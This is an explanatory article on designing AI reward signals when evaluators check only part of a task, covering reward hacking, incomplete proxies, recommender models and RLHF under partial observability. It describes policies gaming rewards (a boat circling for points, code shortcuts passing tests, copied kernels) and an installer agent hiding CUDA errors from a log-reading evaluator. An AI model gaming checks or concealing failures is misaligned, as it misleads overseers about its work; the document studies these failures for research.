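# Designing AI reward signals when evaluators can verify only part of the task

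## How reward training works and what an evaluator can miss

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train programs that play games or control simulated vehicles. They also use it on large language models, after the models have learned to predict text, to make them better at answering questions, writing code or carrying out tasks. The method needs a score for every attempt. A short program can score a sum with a known answer, but for most work that people value, any computable score covers only part of what makes the work good. Training improves whatever raises the score, sometimes at the expense of qualities the score leaves out. The aim of reward design is to choose a score that keeps this damage small.

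### The training loop

Researchers call the system in training the policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into actions or, in a language model, questions into answers. The evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model, judges those outputs. In each round the policy produces a batch of outputs, the evaluator scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy for the next round so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained for 10,400 steps with 512 scored outputs in each, or about 5.3 million in total. That was too many to pay people to read, so programs did the scoring.

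Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the objective for a single question and answer as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,a)],$$

the average reward $R$ over questions $q$ and the answers $a$ that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to them. Training climbs this average by following its gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)],$$

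where $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability of the answer and $\hat{A}$, the advantage, is the amount by which its reward beats some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Whatever the designer wants from the system has to enter through $R$. The formula has no term for how an answer came by its reward.

Training uses a score called the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the score an output would get if everything the designer cares about were measured correctly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while leaving the true reward unchanged or lowering it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the law, reward hacking and over-optimisation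 under one heading.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

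A better training algorithm would not have stopped the boat from circling, because circling was the best strategy under that score. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus given on the way to the goal to make a task easier to learn, and notes that such bonuses can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is a safe form that rewards only changes in a fixed measure of progress, so a boat that returns to where it started loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

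### Who or what gives the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output A beats output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards. An output whose reward is one point higher should therefore win about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward model then scores outputs that no person has seen.

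Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, describes a verifier that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code, it can run tests.

A third option is the model judge, a language model that evaluates outputs, often using a rubric of weighted criteria. Model judges also replace people in RLHF. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough verdict. Yang and colleagues arrange tasks by how easily they can be checked. Short mathematics problems, executable code and logic puzzles are at the easy end,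 open-ended writing is at the other, and "semi-verifiable" tasks, where part of the work can be checked, are in between.

An evaluator that can verify only part of a task makes two kinds of mistakes. It passes some bad outputs (false acceptances) and fails some good ones (false rejections). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker by these two error rates. Suppose a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, and the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the reward still favors right answers, though by less than it would with a perfect checker. This result depends on the errors being random. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, the policy can produce more of that kind,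 and the false acceptance rate rises as training continues.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company used fixed rules instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit learned models in large-scale training. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they can still be incomplete.

### Group-relative scoring

The advantage needs a baseline, and a popular way to get one comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the group:

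$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take four programs written for the same task, with a set of tests as evaluator. Two pass and two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by the number of outputs, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes it out; dividing by one less gives about ±0.87 and changes nothing that matters here.)

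Suppose one of the two programs that pass the tests is a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem. The table compares what training does when the evaluator misses the shortcut with what it would do if the evaluator caught it.

| Program | Reward from the tests | Advantage | Reward if the shortcut fails | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Shortcut | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
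| Faulty program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Faulty program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Because the evaluator wrongly accepts the shortcut, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct program. Training also reinforces the correct program less than it would have otherwise, because when two programs in a group are accepted, each scores above the group average by a smaller margin.

A gap in the tests does the most harm when the policy rarely solves the task honestly. If the shortcut is the only program that passes, it gets the +1.73 itself. In general, a lone success in a group of $G$ outputs gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for a group of 16. Something like this seems to have happened in early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Smaller models copied or wrapped the existing code that they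 should have replaced. According to the paper, these copies were likely the only outputs with any positive reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforced them out of proportion.

### Rewarding steps, and limiting drift

All the rewards in that example are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer or end state, whereas a process reward depends on the steps taken. *DeepSeekMath* tried both. In the process version, a reward model scored each step of a solution, and each piece of text received the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This did better than outcome reward on both mathematics benchmarks used to compare them.

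Yang and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, a method that scores each step of a solution without human labels. A model writes several continuations from a partial solution, and the latest step's score is the fraction of them that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations reach it, the step scores 0.75. This gives finer feedback than scoring only the final answer, but the scores still depend on reaching that answer, so a bad step will score well if the model usually recovers from it.

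Developers often add a drift penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual form,

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the KL divergence) measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The purpose is to stop over-optimisation, which in language models can end in nonsensical text.

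The divergence penalty may offer little protection against a shortcut that passes the tests. Suppose the starting model takes the shortcut in one attempt out of ten and training raises that to every attempt, with nothing else changed. The divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3, so with $\lambda$ at 0.04 the penalty is about 0.09, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Even if the starting model took the shortcut only once in a million attempts, the penalty would be about 0.55. A correct solution that was equally rare at the start would incur the same penalty, because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model.

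Some developers have made the penalty very small or dropped it. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Kevin* set the coefficient to zero to let the model move freely. Later attempts to stabilize training with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning and did not improve stability.

### Three ways a proxy can be wrong

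Reward hacking is hard to measure because the true reward is usually unavailable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used simulations where they could define both the true reward and a proxy for it. They trained policies on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. They sorted their faulty proxies into three types, which they explained using road traffic.

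A proxy is misweighted when it includes the right aims in the wrong proportions. If the true reward combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down, a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight also gives emissions too little weight. A proxy has the wrong ontology when it measures the same concept with a different quantity, such as measuring congestion by average speed when the true reward uses commute time. A proxy has the wrong scope when it covers too small an area or period. If monitoring speed on every road costs too much, a city might monitor only the highways and so push congestion onto local streets.

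The most striking result came from using average speed as the proxy reward. In the simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the policy controls some of the cars. Small policies let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway cars no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute because the cars on the ramp remained stuck there.

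Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies across traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five lowered the true reward, four of them with a sudden change in behaviour as the policy grew. The five were three of the four wrong ontologies, one of the four misweightings and the single wrong scope. Another misweighting, in the Atari game, counted as harmless but lowered the true reward when the researchers trained for longer. The researchers built all nine cases themselves, so the results are weak evidence of which type is most dangerous in general.

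In most of the settings they studied, the proxy reward was positively correlated with the true reward, but reward hacking still happened. A score that tracks quality on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that it will still track quality once a policy optimises it.

In the pandemic simulation, one proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the larger policy imposed them before the public could see signs of infection. Pan and colleagues classify this as wrong ontology, but the label fits awkwardly because no other quantity replaced the missing one. The remedy depends on why the term was missing.

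### Why an aspect goes unverified

Part of good performance can escape the evaluator for four different reasons.

A designer may know that part of a task matters when nobody has a practical way to measure it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch-time instead.

An evaluator may miss part of a task because it isn't shown evidence that exists. When DeepSeek trained a model for helpfulness, the reward model was given only the final summary of each response, without the reasoning before it. DeepSeek did this to interfere less with how the model being trained reasoned. For harmlessness, it had the whole response scored.

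An evaluator can also misjudge an aspect it can see. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The paper attributes this to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. The evidence is indirect, since contest problems do not measure helpfulness and the drop could have other causes. Still, DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards in response, using them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

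Finally, part of the task may be unspecified because nobody thought to ask for it. An evaluator can easily see, measure and correctly judge whether a boat has crossed the finishing line, but OpenAI's score did not include this.

A more capable evaluator helps directly only with misjudgment. A stronger judge who reads the same summary still can't see the reasoning, and counting the targets perfectly in CoastRunners would have given the circling boat the same score. Unseen aspects require more evidence, and unmeasured ones require a new measurement or a better stand-in. For unspecified aspects, someone has to notice the omission, which often happens only after a policy has exploited it. The reasons can also overlap. An evaluator who only ran the tests would not have seen the shortcut among the four programs. If the designer had never ruled out such a shortcut, it was also unspecified, and showing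 the evaluator the code would not have been enough.

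## A recommender rewarded for two of the four things it should achieve

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or posts a user sees next. Engineers reward these systems for clicks, which are only a proxy for the user's well-being. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically to determine when optimising an incomplete reward leaves the designer worse off than not optimising at all.

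### Four attributes and a limited budget

In this model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. The designer's utility $U(s)$, which serves as the true reward, rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, one attribute can go up only if another comes down. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The designer writes a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The system then changes the world continuously, and the proxy either rises to the highest value the constraint allows or grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little about the path the system takes, so their results don't depend on the training algorithm.

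The recommender has four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's finite attention and the space on the screen. The designers put only A and B in the proxy reward.

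Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), a feed that earns little but has high diversity and well-being. The table shows one route that uses the whole budget at every point.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

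At the start, diversity falls by about a seventh of a unit for each unit of revenue gained. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the rate has risen to about seven units of diversity per unit of revenue, and the last 0.14 of proxy reward lowers utility by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress followed by a plateau, which looks like a system settling at its best performance.

Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help, because by symmetry every pair ends at 14.14. But a proxy that included three of the four would end at about 17.3, which is better than the starting 16 even with the fourth attribute at zero. So in this version of the example, an incomplete proxy can still improve on the starting value if it omits few enough attributes.

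### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the system settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose the system has settled while diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly frees resources, because $C$ rises with every attribute. Using those resources to increase revenue raises the proxy. The state was therefore not the best one under the proxy, so the system would not have settled there.

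This is not a disaster by itself, as the three-attribute proxy shows. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually drives utility down to any chosen level $u$, however low. First, for every $u$, the states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ must form a compact set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough.

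The proof uses compactness to guarantee that, among all feasible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can still lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and raise a mentioned one, provided the unmentioned attribute is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$, so an optimiser that keeps raising the proxy score must end up in states with utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is some proxy and some path along which utility keeps returning to $u$ or above.

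The condition fails when attributes trade one for one at every level. If utility and resource use were both simple sums, moving a unit from diversity to revenue would leave both totals unchanged, however often the system did it. The trade does harm only if it gets worse the further it goes, because each added unit of revenue either adds less utility or uses more resources than the last. Most things people value seem to work this way.

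The floor condition is the harder one to judge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares fits their assumptions only above zero. Below zero, lowering diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them, so an optimiser of A + B stops at 14.14 whatever the floor. The full result appears if the constraint is instead that $e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D$ is at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality then can't exceed about 3.9 each when they split the budget equally, however far the other two fall. The final utility is about −12 with floors at −10, and about −192 with floors at −100. A proxy that includes three attributes now fails as well, ending at about −89 with floors at −100. The danger of omitting an attribute therefore depends on how low it can fall, and nobody knows how low that is for a community's well-being.

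### The teacher's bonus

Economists studied a version of this problem long before recommenders existed. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't settle what the parties owe each other in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons: designers can't think of everything, careful design costs money, and nobody knows how to turn some aims into a working reward. For work that an employer can measure only in part, they draw on Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who used the example of a teacher.

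A school can easily measure test scores but can hardly measure creative problem-solving. A conscientious teacher on a fixed salary will spend some hours on each. A bonus for scores rewards only test preparation, so the teacher shifts hours to it from problem-solving. If the lost problem-solving was worth more than the extra preparation, the school does better with a smaller bonus or none, even if it can measure scores perfectly. How strongly to reward a measurable task therefore depends on how the reward affects work on the task that is hard to measure.

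This reasoning assumes that the two tasks compete for the teacher's hours. If working through unfamiliar problems also improves test scores, a bonus for scores rewards problem-solving too, and a strong bonus may be right. In the recommender, higher engagement quality might likewise improve the community's well-being, so the proxy would partly reward an attribute it doesn't include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules this out once the resources run out, because all attributes draw on the same resources.

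The lesson carries over to AI only in part. Unlike the teacher, a policy shaped by reward alone has no motives of its own, and halving a reward doesn't change which behaviour maximises it. Weakening one incentive therefore matters only when something else also influences behaviour, such as another reward term, a drift penalty or habits from earlier training. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a self-driving car may need a deliberately weak reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have an effect.

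The other difference is that human contracts come with unwritten terms. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase not mentioned in the contract, because she expects blame or a bill if she breaks it. A robot with the same written terms has no such reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing another device from contract theory, selling the firm to the agent so that the agent bears all the consequences. This would mean rewarding a social network's news feed for everything that users, advertisers and others value about the network. That widens the proxy, but the designer still has to measure what goes into it.

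### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the economic model over to AI training and draw a stronger conclusion from it. In their version, a policy divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ aspects of quality, and the evaluator covers only $K$ of them. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns. The designer values aspect $i$ with weight $w_i$, but the policy behaves as if the weights were

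$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers aspect } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that aspect. The number $\lambda$, which they call the alignment gap, measures how far the score drives behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy does what the designer wants whether or not anyone checks, and at $\lambda = 1$ it works only for the score.

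Suppose a task has two equally valued aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With one unit of effort to divide, the best split is 0.5 each, for a total value of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.414$. If the evaluator rewards only the first aspect, with weight 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the split becomes 0.8 to 0.2. The total value falls to $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.342$, a loss of about 5 percent.

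Lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.5 changes the split to 0.69 and 0.31 and brings the value back up to 1.387. At a weight of zero, the policy returns to the best split. This illustrates Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak incentives, but it depends on a policy that already half shares the designer's aims and has a fixed amount of effort to divide. A designer training a policy from scratch can't count on either condition.

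The same numbers contradict a corollary in which Wang and Huang state that a covered aspect gets too little effort if its ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is below 1. They propose this ratio as an index that developers could compute before deployment. At a reward weight of 0.5, the first aspect has an index of 0.75, yet it gets 0.69 of the effort when the best share is 0.5. With a fixed budget, whether an aspect gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

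Their main result is that the policy always puts too little effort into what the evaluator leaves out, and they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They say no alignment researcher should deny the axioms behind this result. The proof works when the best plan puts some effort into every aspect. But much of the conclusion is built into the formula for the weights, which raises the weight of every aspect the evaluator covers and lowers the weight of every other. How widely the result applies depends on whether real evaluators and tasks fit that formula.

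One obvious objection is that an evaluator could judge the work as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. They are mistaken, because the designer's own value is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects. If a judge in the worked case scored the sum of both qualities, the policy would choose the 0.5 split, even though $K$ is 1 and $N$ is 2. All reward training uses one number per output. Distortion comes from giving the aspects the wrong relative weights, and leaving one out is the extreme case. Some distortion is still likely, because no real judge will get every weight exactly right.

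Shared effort also weakens the result, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. If effort on the first aspect in the example also produced an equal amount of the second, the best split would be 0.8 to 0.2 and the policy would choose 0.9 to 0.1, for a loss of 1 percent instead of 5. If a single kind of effort produced both, there would be no loss. The loss also shrinks fast as the policy's aims move closer to the designer's. In the original example, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, it is still inevitable but only about 0.1 percent, which can be too small to matter.

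Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who could check five aspects per tool would cover 91 percent of the aspects with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. The count is correct, and it gives anyone who builds checks one tool at a time good reason for concern, but it weights all interactions equally. Wang and Huang also conclude that harm grows without bound as coverage shrinks, but the proposition they rely on proves only that some loss exists.

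### When two rewards can't conflict

So far the results depend on assumptions about resources and effort. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise regardless of such details. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

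where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards under each function. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because one omitted room can never outweigh a room the proxy counts. But this holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen under the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower under the true reward (0.5 against 1).

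Language models are random policies in this sense because they assign probabilities to outputs. On the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The reason is that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the weights set by the reward function. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the same space, and unless the two directions are identical, some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. For the recommender, a change of (+1, +1, −2, −2) raises A + B by 2 and lowers utility by 2. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered, because those sets still allow changes in every direction.

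If the policies are limited to a finite list, a useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward, with one exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the earlier result by excluding cases where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. Every reward function then rises, falls or stays constant along that line, so two functions that differ in any nontrivial way must rank the policies in opposite orders.

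Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, even if training would never reach either of them. A weaker guarantee may be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) establishes unhackability for a set of two policies, the best one under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. For the recommender, this requires only that the policy at the end of optimisation be better than the one at the start. The two-attribute proxy fails that test (14.14 against 16), and the three-attribute proxy passes it.

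A proxy that covers every aim can still fail if it also rewards something the designer wants only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state, which takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. Repeating the cycle then earns about 10 per step. If the proxy mistakenly assigns 50 to the stepping stone, the best policy under the proxy stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Such mistakes can come from human feedback, since people comparing two unfinished attempts tend to favour the one that looks about to succeed. Engagement quality could be such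 a stepping stone if the recommender's designers wanted it only for the sake of well-being.

### Stopping, updating and holding things still

The simplest remedy is to stop early. A designer who stopped the recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) would get the best possible result from a proxy that covers half the aims. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar for highly capable agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They assume that random behaviour does little harm and that skilled pursuit of an unrelated objective does a great deal. Under their conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, while writing a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information from the designer. But the designer can't tell from the proxy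 when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true result has peaked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the designer change the proxy as the work proceeds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which in the recommender is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At (1, 1, 7, 7), sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so A + B is the right proxy at the start. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and beyond that point the designer should reward diversity and well-being. They prove that a proxy based on the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement within some neighbourhood of the current state, so a designer who keeps updating the proxy can make a series of such improvements.

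The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The system must lower diversity only when doing so raises revenue or engagement. Without this assumption, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how fast the designer reacts, and it must not obstruct the updates. The most awkward requirement is that the designer see the whole state at each update, including well-being, which was left out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. The method therefore suits an attribute that designers can check occasionally, perhaps by survey, even if they can't check it for every recommendation. It is little help when nobody can measure the attribute.

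A second approach limits side effects by requiring the system to keep the unmentioned attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. In the recommender, however, this rule also blocks all progress. Fixing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only enough budget to keep revenue and engagement quality at their current levels of (1, 1). Outside the model, designers would also need to know which attributes to keep unchanged. A general penalty on change discourages changes they want, a problem that also arises with agents that operate computers.

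Combining the two remedies works better. In each round, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and freezes the rest. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), a first round on revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. A second round on engagement quality and well-being leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best state in general, given smooth and suitably curved utility and constraint functions. It requires everything the separate remedies require, including a system that can leave an attribute exactly unchanged.

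### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, leave the stated reward as it is and change how the system interprets it. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, written with particular training situations in mind. Their assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a reward that produces truly good behaviour in those situations:

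$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights of the stated and true rewards, $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ describes the path $\xi$ that a system following the stated reward would take there, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

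"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on a grid called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training maps contain no lava, and the test maps are 5 percent lava. A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid lava. A robot that uses the inference recognises that the stated reward gives it no information about lava, because any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training. It therefore plans for the worst of the plausible weights and avoids the lava. In a harder test, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since lava could then be classified as a target.

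Suppose the recommender's designers chose A + B after trials in which diversity and well-being never changed. Those trials can't distinguish A + B from A + B + C + D. A cautious system that maximises its worst-case gain over those two candidates, measured from the starting state, stops at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state. If the designers add a third candidate that counts diversity and well-being double, the system stops earlier, at about (3.2, 3.2, 6.3, 6.3), with a utility of 19. So the result depends on which candidates the designers think to include. The system also needs some observation that reflects well-being, or it can't detect that a plan would change well-being.

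Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They add that their method handles only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and that it has to solve a planning problem many times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the true reward take any form, as long as Bayesian inference over the candidates is feasible.

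The model of the designer is the weakest part, because it treats errors as random. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) relies more heavily on this assumption. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than writing one that works in all of them, and the method combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true reward. Independent errors tend to cancel out. But a designer who never thinks of the community's well-being will leave it out of every reward, and each environment where well-being could have changed the outcome will then make the system more confident that it doesn't matter.

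## A software installer judged from its log

The recommender failed because its designers left two aims out of the reward. Even a person who cares about everything that matters can cause a similar failure if they judge a system after seeing only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this condition, called partial observability. It already occurs with chatbots that search the web, because users rate the answers without seeing the pages the model read. The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a computer while a person judges its work from a log file.

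### What the person sees and believes

The agent should install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs run calculations on the card. After installing the drivers, it can stop, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation leaves a confirmation in the log with or without `2>/dev/null`. A failed one leaves an error message, or nothing if the agent discarded the errors.

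Installing the drivers alone gives a return (the total reward for an attempt) of 1, and installing both the drivers and CUDA gives 11. If CUDA fails after the drivers succeed, the return is −4. Hiding the failure lowers the return by a further $r$, which represents how much the person minds concealment.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped, or it may have hidden a failure. If the person gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_H$, this silence appears to be worth

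$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

The table uses $r = 1$ and a suspicion $p_H$ of 0.5.

| What happens with CUDA | What the log shows | True return | Return as it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| It installs | A confirmation | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the errors are logged | An error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the agent discards the errors | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

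The person compares attempts in pairs. Lang and colleagues assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the return the person expects after reading each log. Someone who saw everything would prefer the honest failure to the hidden one 73 percent of the time, because its return is one point higher. Someone who sees only the logs prefers the hidden failure 88 percent of the time, because they expect a return two points higher from a log with no error message than from one with an error. Standard RLHF fits its reward model to these choices as if the person had seen the whole attempt, so the model scores hidden failures above honest ones.

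If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Apparent return at $p_H = 0.5$ | Apparent return at $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training selects the option with the highest apparent return, which is discarding errors when suspicion is 0.5 and honest logging when suspicion is 0.9. Honest logging is actually the best option.

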